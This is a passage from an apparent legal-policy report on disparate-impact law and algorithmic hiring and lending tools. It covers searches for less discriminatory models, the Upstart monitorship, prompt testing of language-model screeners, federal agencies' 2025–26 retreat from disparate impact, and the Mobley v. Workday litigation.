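| Group A: good applicants selected | 45 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Group A: other applicants selected | 15 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Group B: good applicants selected | 35 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Group B: other applicants selected | 5 of 50 | 10 of 50 |
| Correct decisions | 160 of 200 | 160 of 200 |
| Selection rates, A and B | 60%, 40% | 50%, 50% |
| Impact ratio | 0.67 | 1.00 |

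Both models are 80% accurate, overall and within each group. Model 1's mistakes mostly help group A and hurt group B, while Model 2's mistakes affect both groups equally.

A model that made no mistakes would have no errors to redistribute across groups, so Black and colleagues accept that a very accurate model may allow only a small reduction in disparity. But they point out that models used in areas covered by civil rights law often make many errors.

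Developers routinely try different inputs, ways of filling in missing data, and training settings, then keep the most accurate version of the model. Black and colleagues propose that developers also record each version's disparity and choose the least discriminatory of those that are similarly accurate. Changing what the model predicts can also reduce disparity. In one study of American tax data, models that predicted how much money an audit would recover had less disparate impact than models that predicted only whether there was fraud.

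### The proposed duty to search

Black and colleagues draw on multiplicity to argue that it makes little sense to call a company's model "necessary" if the company could have found an equally accurate one with less disparate impact through reasonable effort. They conclude that a company defending its model at the second step of a case should have to show that it made a reasonable search for alternatives. The plaintiff could still propose one at the third step.

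Under the usual reading of Title VII, the plaintiff has to find the alternative. Black and colleagues consider this impractical because the company has the data, the expertise and the unfinished models. They also find some support in older cases for putting this burden on the employer. In *Robinson v. Lorillard Corp.*, soon after *Griggs*, a federal appeals court required employers to show that no acceptable alternative had less racial impact. The Supreme Court described the present third step in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975) but didn't expressly reject the earlier approach. As late as 2006, in *EEOC v. Dial Corp.*, an appeals court treated the lack of alternatives as part of the employer's burden.

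This history makes the proposal plausible, but it doesn't establish a general duty to search, because the 1991 Act left it to the plaintiff to show an alternative. The Guidelines come closer to what Black and colleagues want, because they direct an employer conducting a validity study to investigate suitable alternatives, including other ways of using the same test.

The law is also unclear about how good an alternative must be. The 1991 Act refers to the law "as it existed on June 4, 1989", the day before the Supreme Court decided *Wards Cove*, but the Court had not settled the point by then. Under the Guidelines, an alternative must be "substantially equally valid". Some courts have required it to be "equally effective", while the EEOC suggested "comparably effective" in 2023. The housing department rejected the equal effectiveness standard for housing cases, but the Justice Department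 now insists on it for employment, as the next section explains.

Courts have also not settled when cost justifies rejecting an alternative. The *Lorillard* court held that avoiding some added administrative expense could not justify discrimination, but later courts have rejected expensive alternatives, especially when it was unclear that they would reduce the disparity. Black and colleagues would expect more effort from a company when the disparity is larger, when the company has more resources, and when its competitors already do more. They would not let a company count money already spent on a model it deployed without considering disparate impact.

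### What the mathematics permits

Laufer and colleagues examine what a search can achieve in principle. They first show that past results alone cannot define a less discriminatory alternative. If no two applicants are identical, some decision rule will always have perfect accuracy on one set of past applicants and zero disparity on another. Such a rule could list the good applicants in the first set and select everyone in the second, which would not help an employer assess new applicants.

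They therefore define an alternative by its projected performance on people it has not yet assessed. It must be reasonable to expect the new model to be at least as accurate as the original for these people, with a significantly smaller gap in selection rates. Such projections usually rely on data held back from training. In court, both sides may already have seen all the data, so judges would also have to consider whether the proposed model is so complex that it may have memorised past cases.

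Their first theorem says when a model with no disparity can match the original's performance. They measure performance as the share of good applicants selected minus λ times the share of other applicants selected, where λ is the relative cost of selecting an unsuitable person. Group 1 has *n*₁ members, of whom a share *b*₁ are good applicants, and group 2 has *n*₂ members with a lower share, *b*₂. There are *n*₊ good applicants and *n*₋ others in total. If the rule may make some decisions at random, an alternative with zero disparity and at least equal performance exists if and only if the original's performance is no higher than:

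*T* = 1 − min(*n*₁/*n*₊, λ*n*₂/*n*₋) × (*b*₁ − *b*₂)

Suppose each group has 100 applicants, of whom 50 in group 1 and 30 in group 2 are suitable, and λ is 1. A perfect model would select only those 80. Adding 20 unsuitable applicants from group 2 equalises the selection rates with the smallest loss in score. Those 20 are a sixth of all the unsuitable applicants, so *T* is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. A tool that selects 80% of suitable applicants and 20% of unsuitable ones scores 0.80 − 0.20, or 0.60. This is below *T*, so an equally good rule with no disparity must exist.

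The theorem proves that such a rule exists but doesn't show that anyone could find it, because it assumes full knowledge of which applicants are good, and an employer has only résumés and past records. Laufer and colleagues use the theorem to rebut a narrower argument, that there is always a trade-off between accuracy and equal selection rates when groups differ in their share of good applicants. That trade-off is unavoidable only for models that are already extremely accurate.

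Laufer and colleagues' second theorem shows that, even with full information about the population, deciding whether any rule has a smaller disparity and at least equal performance is NP-complete. No known method solves every case of such a problem in a time that grows only moderately with its size. However, they also give an efficient method, again assuming full information, for getting as close as desired to the smallest possible disparity. If the law requires an alternative to be noticeably better, the difficulty of finding the best one is a weak defence.

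They also tried a simple search on two public datasets. They trained up to 100 versions of a model, picked the one with the smallest disparity on an evaluation set, and measured its disparity again on new data. On a dataset about income, the search narrowed the gap in selection rates by about one percentage point for one kind of model and slightly improved its performance. On a much smaller dataset about German credit applicants, no version of the search reliably reduced the disparity.

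The model chosen in each search was often not the least discriminatory one on new data. On the income data, the chosen model was the least discriminatory in 30% to 73% of searches, depending on the method. On the German data, it was the least discriminatory in only 0.4% to 1.8% of searches, about the same as picking one of 100 models at random.

Black and colleagues suggest that if a company found a less discriminatory model and rejected it, that could be evidence against the company in court. Laufer and colleagues warn that even a company that searches honestly will often reject models that later turn out to have less disparity. The two positions are compatible if courts judge the company's choice by the data it had at the time. A court deciding which model the company should use from now on has good reason to consider the later data too.

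### When to stop searching

Companies have complained that a duty to search would have no natural end, because the next model might always be better. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, offer a stopping rule. The company first decides how much reduction in disparity would justify the cost of training one more model. Call this γ. It then trains models one at a time and keeps track of *u*, the smallest disparity so far. After *t* models, where *t* is at least 2, it calculates:

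*p* = 1 − [(*t* − 1)/δ + 1]^(−1/(*t* − 1))

Here δ is the acceptable risk of error, such as 5%, and *p* is an upper limit on the chance that the next model will beat the best one so far. Since no disparity can be less than zero, the next model cannot improve on the best by more than *u*. The company stops when *u* × *p* falls below γ.

When the search stops, the expected reduction in true disparity from training one more model is at most γ, with probability at least 1 − δ. This guarantee holds regardless of when that is, so the company doesn't have to choose the number of models in advance.

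Suppose the company has trained 60 models and the smallest gap in selection rates is 5 percentage points. With δ at 5%, *p* is 11.3%, so the expected gain from another model is at most 0.57 points. After 1,000 models with the same best result, the limit would be 0.05 points. These limits are cautious. On average, a 61st random model has a 1 in 61 chance (1.6%) of being the best so far, but *p* is set higher to allow for an unlucky search.

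Hays and colleagues tested the rule on income, employment and mortgage data, using three standard types of model. Retraining often changed the disparity by up to about 20 percentage points, while accuracy usually varied by less than five points. After about 60 models, training one more reduced the disparity by only hundredths of a percentage point on average. Under the rule, training typically continued for tens of models after it had stopped being worthwhile, and for longer on the mortgage data. Each model cost about $0.00004 to train, but the researchers used only 3,000 records at a time. Lenders have far larger datasets, which make training more expensive and probably make the models more alike.

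The guarantee has three main conditions:

- The models must be independent products of one fixed random procedure.
- Every model the company counts must meet its business needs.
- Because the company measures disparity on limited data, luck must flatter each new best model at least as much, on average, as it flattered the previous one.

Most importantly, the guarantee applies only to continuing the same search. If a thousand retrained models all penalise employment gaps, their results don't show whether a model that ignores those gaps would be less discriminatory.

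### Evidence for a plaintiff with little access

Plaintiffs rarely have the company's model, its full data or enough computing power to train an alternative. Cen and colleagues propose a way to estimate whether a better model exists without building it. When models are plotted by prediction error and disparity, the best achievable ones form a curve called the Pareto frontier, along which disparity can't be reduced without increasing error. They plot this curve for small models and extrapolate it to large ones.

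The plaintiff trains several small models, each with a different penalty for disparity, and fits this formula to the best of them:

lowest error at disparity *d* = *a* + *b*/*N*^α + *b*/*D*^β + *f*(*d*)

*N* is the size of the model and *D* is the amount of training data. The function *f* determines the curve's shape and has three constants, which brings the total to seven, so as few as seven small models could be enough to estimate them. The plaintiff then substitutes the size of the company's model and the amount of its training data. If the company's model has a 15-point gap in selection rates and the curve has an 8-point gap at the same error, an alternative with a gap at least 7 points smaller should exist.

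The company would have to supply test data, a small sample of its training data and estimates of *N* and *D*. It would disclose much less than if it handed over the model, but a court might hesitate to accept a curve in place of an actual alternative.

The mathematical result is an upper limit on the error of the best models, so the true frontier can only be more favourable to the plaintiff. But the result depends on measuring error in one particular way, and on assuming that group membership has a simple relationship to the outcome and that the best models fall short of the ideal predictor by a constant amount. Cen and colleagues tested the formula only on artificial data with 10,000 records, varying the size of the model but not the amount of data. The curves fitted well, even when one assumption was false, but several different sets of constants fitted about equally well and could give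 different answers for a much larger model.

The method is also better suited to models that a developer trains to predict a yes-or-no outcome. An employer that writes a prompt for a general-purpose language model hasn't trained anything on job performance, and the model's developer may not disclose its size. A plaintiff challenging such a tool would probably do better to test other prompts.

### The Upstart dispute

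Lenders have more experience than employers with these searches, because they eventually learn who repaid. The best-documented example is Upstart, which assesses loan applicants using machine learning and unconventional data. After concerns about discrimination, it agreed to let an independent monitor examine its model. Black and colleagues recount that the monitor found the model approved Black applicants significantly less often than white applicants, and that the difference was large enough to matter in practice.

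The monitor then tried every possible combination of the model's existing inputs and adjusted its training settings. It judged the accuracy of each version by Upstart's own measure, which combined errors in predicting default and early repayment. The monitor reasoned that any alternative within the measure's margin of uncertainty served Upstart's purpose about as well as the original. By this standard, it found several less discriminatory alternatives.

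Upstart declined to adopt the monitor's approach, saying the alternative would "unacceptably compromise the accuracy of its models". Upstart and the monitor could not agree on how to decide whether an alternative performs comparably, and the monitorship ended in an impasse. Identifying viable alternatives had taken most of two years, and Upstart changed its model before the monitor could recommend one. Black and colleagues cite the delay as a reason to make companies search for alternatives while they are developing a model.

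The monitor's argument was reasonable, since Upstart had already accepted that much uncertainty when it deployed the original model. But failing to detect a loss of accuracy doesn't show that the loss is small, just as an inconclusive name-swap test doesn't show that names have no effect. If a model's error is 10%, give or take half a percentage point, an alternative measured at 10.4% would fall within the margin but could easily be worse by an amount that matters to a lender. The margin would also shrink as more loans matured, so the same alternative could pass one year and fail the next.

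A fairer test would set the largest acceptable loss in advance, preferably in money, and run both models on the same past loans. Many chance errors would then affect both models equally and cancel out, so the comparison would have a smaller margin of error than the separate results would imply. The two sides would still have to agree on the acceptable loss, which is a legal and commercial judgement. In cases against the finance arms of Honda and Toyota, the CFPB pointed to alternative pricing policies even though each would have reduced the lenders' interest revenue, which suggests that the agency didn't always expect alternatives to preserve all of a lender's revenue.

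### Searching with a language model

An employer that uses a language model can search for a less discriminatory alternative without training a new model. It can run stored applications through different versions of the tool and compare the results. Testing 60 versions on 400 applications takes only 24,000 requests.

| What to vary | Example | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Use another developer's model with the same prompt | Whether the cutoff still selects the same number of people |
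| Prompt | Leave out the description of the company's culture | Whether the change helps with other job advertisements too |
| Rubric | Score each job requirement separately instead of "overall fit" | Whether each requirement matters for the job |
| Redaction | Delete names, colleges or employment dates | Whether other clues still reveal the group |
| Threshold | Interview the top 40% instead of the top 20% | The cost of the extra interviews |
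| Human review | Have a recruiter read applications just below the cutoff | The results of the whole process, including the recruiter's choices |

With an open model, the employer could also try editing the model's internal calculations, as Karvonen and Marks did. Black and colleagues add that the best alternative may not be an algorithm.

The cause of the disparity determines which changes are worth trying first. If a tool penalises employment gaps, deleting employment dates or telling the model to ignore gaps might help, but deleting names will not. The reverse is true if the tool responds to names. Lowering the cutoff often raises the impact ratio whatever the cause. Under the EEOC's Guidelines, cutoffs should normally reflect acceptable proficiency in the job, so an employer with an unusually high cutoff may find this the easiest change to justify.

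Suppose an employer compares three prompts. To measure validity, it scores the old applications of 600 current employees hired before it had the tool, and correlates the scores with their performance. To measure the impact ratio, it scores 400 recent applicants, 200 from each of two groups, and counts the 150 with the highest scores as selected.

| Prompt | Validity | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
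|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Rates overall fit (current) | 0.32 | 86 | 64 | 0.74 |
| 2. Scores each requirement and ignores gaps | 0.31 | 82 | 68 | 0.83 |
| 3. Scores basic qualifications only | 0.22 | 77 | 73 | 0.95 |

Prompt 2 is the obvious candidate because it satisfies the four-fifths rule and has almost the same validity as Prompt 1. If performance follows a bell curve, the people selected by Prompt 1 would perform about 0.32 standard deviations better than the average applicant, and those selected by Prompt 2 about 0.31 better.

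The figure for Prompt 3 is only 0.22, so the employer would lose nearly a third of the tool's benefit. The employer could choose Prompt 3 voluntarily, but a plaintiff would struggle to show that it works equally well.

Even the case for Prompt 2 depends on the legal standard. It looks "substantially equally valid", but an employer could argue that 0.31 is not equal to 0.32. The difference is too small to tell from the data which prompt is more valid. If the two prompts' scores have a correlation of 0.9, the 95% confidence interval for the loss of validity runs from about −0.02 to 0.04, so Prompt 2 could be slightly more valid than Prompt 1 or noticeably less valid. The employer should therefore decide before the search how much loss of validity it will accept.

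### Retesting the best of 60

The improvement in the impact ratio is also uncertain, because Prompt 2 selected only four more people from group B than Prompt 1 did, and four fewer from group A. Such small differences are especially misleading when an employer tries many versions and keeps the best.

Suppose the employer tests 60 prompts on these 400 applicants, and all 60 have a true impact ratio of 0.80. With 200 people in each group, a measured ratio typically misses the true one by about 0.10. Much of this error is shared by all the prompts because they score the same people, but suppose each prompt also has its own error of about 0.05. The highest of 60 random values is typically about 2.3 standard deviations above the average, so the best prompt would have a measured ratio of about 0.80 + 2.3 × 0.05, or 0.92. That would look like a large improvement, but the ratio would probably fall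 back to around 0.80 on the next 400 applicants.

The EEOC's Guidelines warn that picking a few procedures out of many tends to inflate estimates of validity, and they recommend large samples or testing the choice on other data. Black and colleagues want companies to test reductions in disparity just as rigorously.

The employer should therefore set some applicants aside before the search begins and use them only to compare the winning prompt with the current one. Another 400 applicants may not be enough. If the new ratio were 0.83, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.64 to 1.07, where a value above 1 means group B is selected more often. With 4,000 applicants, the interval would be about 0.77 to 0.90. Scoring the same applicants with both prompts makes the comparison more precise. If the winning prompt fails this comparison, the employer needs new applicants for the next attempt,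 because reusing the same reserve would bring back the original problem.

Hays and colleagues suggest that their stopping rule could apply to prompts if the developer samples them at random. Prompt writers usually revise the wording after seeing the last result, and the rule's guarantee doesn't cover a search in which earlier results influence later attempts. An employer could meet the condition by building a large set of prompts in advance and drawing from it at random, but it would still need to test the chosen prompt on new applicants to find out how well it performs.

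### Is the search itself disparate treatment?

Some critics argue that an employer who chooses a tool because of its racial results is making a decision based on race. The Supreme Court held in *Ricci* that the city could not discard its promotion exam on the ground that too many successful candidates were white, and in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) that colleges could not use race as a factor in choosing individual students. If an employer rejects Prompt 1 because it selects too few Black applicants, a white applicant whom that prompt would have selected might make a similar complaint.

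Federal agencies now make a broader version of this argument. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026) reports the Justice Department's view that the EEOC's guidelines pressure employers into race-based decisions. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously required the same evidence from majority and minority plaintiffs in disparate treatment cases, so white applicants who sue face no extra burden. Cen and colleagues point out that the risk of such lawsuits can discourage employers from looking for alternatives at all.

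Black and colleagues reply that *SFFA* rested mainly on the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause, which doesn't apply directly to private companies. They also distinguish between using race to make a decision about a person and considering racial results when choosing a general rule. In *SFFA*, an applicant's race could tip the decision about that applicant. Under Prompt 2, every applicant faces the same instructions and cutoff, and the model isn't told to consider anyone's race. They argue that this is a neutral way to pursue equality, and that the law has long allowed such methods. They accept that some other methods, such as training a model to equalise selection rates, may raise legal concerns.

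This distinction is persuasive for a prompt that removes an irrelevant penalty, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. A neutral rule can still be unlawful if the employer adopts it to disadvantage a racial group, and someone who tests 60 prompts and keeps the one with the smallest racial disparity has plainly considered race. But Title VII also makes an employer liable for refusing a less discriminatory alternative, and nobody could apply that provision without comparing how two procedures affect different racial groups.

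Under *Ricci*, an employer that compares prompts on past applications before a hiring round begins is in a much stronger position than one that sees this week's shortlist, dislikes its racial makeup and runs the same applicants through another prompt. The majority objected to discarding an exam after candidates had taken it and relied on the results, but wrote that employers may consider, before they give a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. An employer that compares prompts in advance is in a stronger position still if it can give a job-related reason for its choice, such as having no evidence that employment gaps predict poor performance.

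## What American federal agencies and courts accept as evidence

Since April 2025, federal agencies have withdrawn most of their support for disparate impact claims. But they cannot repeal the statutes that allow those claims, and private plaintiffs can still sue and win with evidence that no longer persuades the EEOC to act.

### What the agencies have withdrawn

President Trump signed Executive Order 14281 on April 23, 2025, directing agencies to stop using disparate impact as far as the law allows. He also told the heads of several agencies to review pending cases that relied on it. These agencies included the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), the CFPB and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices.

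According to Mondaq, the EEOC reportedly issued a directive to close all complaints based on disparate impact by September 2025. A complainant whose case is closed gets a notice of the right to sue and normally has 90 days to go to court, but loses the help of investigators who can demand an employer's records before any lawsuit begins.

The EEOC is also withdrawing the Uniform Guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule and validation standards. The National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) describes two separate actions, one of which would rescind the interpretive parts of the Guidelines. A final rule for that rescission is planned for November 2026, with an effective date in January 2027. By October the agency had sent the rescission to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The Guidelines stay in place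 until a final rule takes effect.

The second action, still a proposal in July, would end employers' duty to keep records that allow an analysis of hiring by race, sex and ethnicity. It matters more than the first to anyone testing a hiring tool, because courts can keep using the four-fifths rule without the Guidelines, but nobody can calculate selection rates if the employer didn't keep the records.

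On October 29, 2026, the EEOC announced that it had revoked its guidance on arrest and conviction records (Law360, *EEOC Eliminates Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance*). In December, Hsu (2026) reported in *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* that the agency had voted 2–1 to stop collecting figures on the race and sex of companies' workers. The EEOC had used these figures for six decades to look for signs of discrimination, although they cover employees, not applicants, and so never showed whom a hiring tool rejected.

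In lending, the CFPB removed the "effects test", as disparate impact is usually called in credit law, from Regulation B effective July 21, 2026. Its proposal relied on the wording of the statutes. Title VII refers to practices that adversely affect people and the Fair Housing Act to practices that make housing unavailable to them, while the Equal Credit Opportunity Act only forbids discrimination "on the basis of" certain traits. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the credit statute allows disparate impact claims, so private plaintiffs relied heavily on the regulation. They have probably lost more from this change than from anything the EEOC has done.

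HUD proposed in January 2026 to delete its disparate impact regulation and leave the standard to the courts. The FTC joined the federal retreat in August. The position differs considerably from one statute to another:

| Statute | Federal agencies' position | Private disparate impact claims |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII (race, sex, religion and national origin at work) | The EEOC no longer pursues them, and the Justice Department would restrict them | Allowed by the 1991 text |
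| Age Discrimination in Employment Act | The Justice Department's 2026 opinion leaves age aside | Allowed for employees, but courts disagree about applicants |
| Americans with Disabilities Act | The opinion concerns only Title VII | Allowed by the statute's ban on criteria that screen out disabled people without justification |
| Fair Housing Act | HUD has proposed deleting its regulation | Allowed by a 2015 Supreme Court decision |
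| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | The CFPB rejects them | Uncertain |
| Title VI (programmes that receive federal money) | The Justice Department removed its own rule in December 2025 | Not allowed since a 2001 Supreme Court decision |

### The Justice Department's three standards

The government sets out its legal argument most fully in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (June 9, 2026). The Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch on the law, wrote it at the request of the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas.

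The Office argues that if employers can lose a lawsuit because of unequal results alone, they will make decisions by race to avoid being sued. The Constitution forbids the government to require racial discrimination, so in the Office's view it also forbids pressuring private employers into it. Rather than conclude that Congress's text is invalid, the Office reads it narrowly, as a way to detect practices that are likely to be intentionally discriminatory. This reading has three standards:

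1. **Business necessity.** The employer needs to show only that the practice is a rational way to serve a valid business purpose. Common selection procedures, such as aptitude tests and background checks, are presumed to be job related.
2. **Causation.** The plaintiff must show that the particular practice caused the disparity, and that outside factors or the employer's other practices did not.
3. **Alternatives.** The plaintiff must prove that another available practice has less impact and is equally effective, taking account of cost. If its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer wins.

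A plaintiff would probably lose under the third standard in the earlier example of an employer comparing three prompts. Prompt 2 had a smaller disparity than the current prompt and almost the same validity. But with 600 employees, the estimated loss of validity had a margin of error of about ±0.03, so the employer could easily call Prompt 2's effectiveness debatable. Reducing the margin to ±0.01 would take about 5,400 employees, and few employers have that many people in one job.

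Former EEOC officials, including former chairs Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a reply on July 1. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), they argue that Title VII has never been limited to intentional discrimination and since 1964 has also prohibited practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of job opportunities. They object that the Office relies heavily on Justice Scalia's concurrence in *Ricci*, which no other justice joined. They also warn that the opinion would let employers use AI screening tools without validating them, and call disparate impact "one of the few legal guardrails" for such tools.

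The former officials have the better argument about the text. The 1991 Act requires the employer to prove that a practice is job related, and a presumption that it is job related largely reverses that burden. The basis for the third standard is also weak. When the Office quotes the statute's provision on alternatives, it adds the words "an equally effective" in brackets, because Congress did not write them. It takes them from *Wards Cove*, which the Court decided one day after the date Congress chose as the reference point for this part of the law. The Court was quoting a 1988 opinion that predates the reference point but had the support of only four justices.

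In *Griggs*, the Supreme Court ruled against Duke Power while accepting a finding that the company had no discriminatory intent, which is another difficulty for the Office. The Office replies that there was at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination, since the company had segregated its jobs and introduced its new test requirement on the day Title VII took effect. This is a fair account of the company's history, but the Court did not give that risk as the reason for its ruling.

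The Office's opinion deserves more weight as a prediction of what the Supreme Court will do. In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), the Court interpreted a ban on discriminatory results in voting as covering only situations that strongly suggest intentional discrimination, and the Office wants the same approach to Title VII. The former officials answer that *Callais* concerned legislators who had deliberately drawn a voting district by race, and that an employer using a neutral test is very different. Until the Court takes up the question, the Office's opinion guides federal agencies but doesn't bind judges.

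### What courts ask of statistics

Courts were already strict about statistical evidence before the federal retreat. In *Wards Cove*, the plaintiffs showed that an Alaskan salmon company's unskilled cannery jobs went mainly to nonwhite workers and its better-paid jobs mainly to white workers. The Supreme Court held that this comparison proved little, because the cannery workers were not necessarily qualified for the other jobs or seeking them. It also required plaintiffs to identify the specific practice that caused a disparity. Congress largely kept that requirement in the 1991 Act.

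In *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Court held, five to four, that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims, but it also warned that courts must enforce a "robust causality requirement" so that defendants are not liable for disparities they did not create. A non-profit organisation had shown that Texas approved tax credits for 49.7% of proposed housing units in areas where fewer than 10% of residents were white, but only 37.4% in areas where at least 90% were white. It argued that this pattern kept Black tenants out of white suburbs. When the case returned to the trial court, the judge ruled against the non-profit because it had not identified a specific policy that caused the difference.

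A plaintiff challenging a language model therefore needs figures for each stage of the hiring process. Suppose a model passes 100 of 200 applicants from group A and 70 of 200 from group B, and recruiters then interview half of the people it passed in each group. The interview rates are 25% and 17.5%, for an impact ratio of 0.70, and the whole disparity comes from the model. If the model had passed 100 people from each group and recruiters had interviewed 50 and 35 of them, the interview rates would be the same, but the model would have caused none of the disparity.

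A plaintiff may also need to show what in the model's scoring produces the disparity. For example, rescoring the same résumés with their employment gaps filled in shows how much of the disparity comes from the model's penalty for gaps. That penalty is the practice at issue, so the employer could be held responsible for it even though it did not create the gaps. Duke Power did not create the difference in high school graduation rates, but the Supreme Court in *Griggs* held it responsible for making a diploma a condition of transfer.

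### Who can sue over a paired test

To sue in federal court, a plaintiff must have standing, which requires a concrete injury. A researcher who applies for a job only to test an employer doesn't want the job, so being turned down may not count as an injury.

The leading case is *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982). A Black tester and a white tester separately asked a Virginia company about renting a flat. The company told the Black tester several times that nothing was available, but told the white tester that it had vacancies. The Supreme Court held that the Black tester could sue, although she did not intend to rent and may have expected a false answer. The Fair Housing Act gives "any person" a right to truthful information about available housing, and the company had violated that right. The white tester had received truthful information, so he had no claim on this ground.

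Title VII contains no similar right to information, and appeals courts have disagreed about whether employment testers can sue. The federal appeals court in Washington held in 1994 that testers could not seek an injunction because they had not shown that the employer was likely to harm them again. In *Kyles v. J.K. Guardian Security Services* (2000), the appeals court in Chicago allowed two Black testers to sue an employer under Title VII even though neither wanted the job.

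An ordinary name-swap test is further from *Havens* than either of those cases, because its applicants are invented and nobody has been refused anything. An organisation that runs the test can't easily show an injury of its own either. In *Havens*, a fair housing group could sue because the company's conduct had allegedly impaired its housing counselling. But in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Supreme Court called *Havens* an unusual case and held that an organisation can't create standing simply by spending money to oppose a defendant's actions. A group therefore probably can't sue just because it spent money testing a language model. It can publish the result, or offer it as evidence in a case brought by a real applicant.

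### What a test of a bare model would prove

Even in a case brought by a real applicant, a name-swap test of a bare model would prove little about one employer's tool. The federal rules of evidence require an expert's method to be reliable and to fit the facts of the case. An employer could object that the expert used a different prompt, different applications and no cutoff. These objections are serious because a bare-model test could miss an effect in the employer's tool or find one that the tool doesn't have. Karvonen and Marks found that adding details about a real company to a simple prompt can produce a name effect that was not there before.

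Such a test is more useful at the start of a lawsuit. To survive a motion to dismiss, a plaintiff needs only plausible allegations. Evidence that the employer uses a particular model, together with a large name effect for that model in similar jobs, would make an allegation of bias more plausible. It could also help persuade a judge to let the plaintiff's expert test the deployed tool. An employer that refused to disclose its prompt would find it harder to object that the expert had used the wrong one.

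A plaintiff claiming disparate impact would still need selection rates for real applicants.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

The plaintiffs in the most important American case on AI hiring tools now need such data. Workday sells software that employers use to manage job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the company in 2023, saying he had applied for more than 100 jobs through its software and never been hired. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

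#### Who is liable

Workday argues that it isn't responsible, because its customers make the hiring decisions. Judge Rita Lin rejected Mobley's theory that the company is an employment agency, since it doesn't recruit candidates for employers. But she allowed him to argue that it is an "agent" of its customers, because it was plausible that employers had delegated to Workday their traditional function of rejecting or advancing candidates (Akin Gump, *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, 2026).

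On June 22, 2026, she extended this reasoning to California law. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, she relied on a 2023 California Supreme Court decision that makes an employer's agent directly liable for its own conduct. The plaintiffs therefore don't have to prove a violation by each customer to hold Workday liable. She also held that the state's law can apply to applicants outside California, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters.

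If this reasoning survives on appeal, a company that supplies a finished hiring tool could be liable even though an employer chooses whom to hire. It is less clear that the developer of a general-purpose language model would be liable, because an employer that writes its own prompt delegates less to the developer than Workday's customers allegedly delegate to Workday.

#### What the plaintiffs allege

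Mobley's surviving federal claims are for disparate impact by race, age and disability. Three other plaintiffs have since joined him, and the lawsuit now includes sex discrimination claims. In the June ruling, Lin dismissed a new claim about Asian American applicants, but only because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it.

She kept a disability claim that closely resembles the example of the gap-penalising tool. The plaintiffs allege that Workday's software can detect signs of illness, such as medical leave, and screen out applicants because of them. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) gives employment gaps as an example of these signs. A name-swap test could not confirm or refute this allegation. Workday has replied publicly that its technology considers only qualifications and not protected traits, but this does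 not answer the allegation, because a tool can penalise the consequences of a disability without considering the disability itself.

The age claim also depends on whether the federal age discrimination statute protects job applicants, and not only employees, from disparate impact. Workday argued in January 2026 that it does not, and HR Dive reports that two federal appeals courts agree. Lin disagreed, and in July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to the case history in Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The age claim is relatively safe from the Justice Department's argument. The Office of Legal Counsel left age out of that argument because the Constitution does not treat age classifications with the same suspicion as racial ones.

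All of these rulings concern what the plaintiffs may try to prove. No court has yet found that Workday's tools disadvantage anyone.

#### What discovery could yield

During discovery, when each side can demand evidence from the other, the plaintiffs asked for the results of Workday's own bias tests. A magistrate judge denied the request on May 29, 2026. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that attorney-client privilege protected the results because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the tests to give legal advice. Workday did not waive the privilege by publicly mentioning that it tests for bias.

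The judge also refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data, because Workday had no legal right to obtain the data on demand. The plaintiffs had subpoenaed some of the customers, who told them to ask Workday. The judge encouraged the parties to find a solution. The plaintiffs need the applicant data more than any other records, because the data could show each applicant's score, what the employer did next and perhaps the applicant's race or age.

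The plaintiffs won access to Workday's reports to the government about its own workforce. Workday uses the same tools in its own hiring, so the reports may help show whether it knew of possible disparities. They are weak evidence of what the tools do, because the standard annual report counts employees by race and sex but omits rejected applicants, age and disability.

The plaintiffs also told the customers that they did not need applicants' names. That protects privacy, but an expert needs names and addresses to estimate missing race data with BISG, so the racial claim will depend on applicants who reported their race. Age is easier to infer, because graduation dates and work histories are good indicators.

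#### One tool or thousands

In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to join the age claim. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that she found the plaintiffs had sufficiently alleged a "unified policy" of using Workday's recommendation system to score or screen applicants. More than 15,000 people have joined.

On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up that group and to reject proposed nationwide classes for the other claims. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes Workday's argument that the case does not concern a single tool. The plaintiffs challenge three features, which two companies built and trained on different data, and each customer decides whether to turn them on and how to configure them. Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored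 the people in the age group.

In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue as a class because they had no common policy to challenge, only many separate decisions by local managers. A shared algorithm is more likely to count as a common policy than managers' discretion, but the argument is weaker if every employer configures it differently.

It is also a sound statistical objection to pooling all the applicants. Suppose two employers use the same tool:

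| | Group A applicants | Group A selected | Group B applicants | Group B selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
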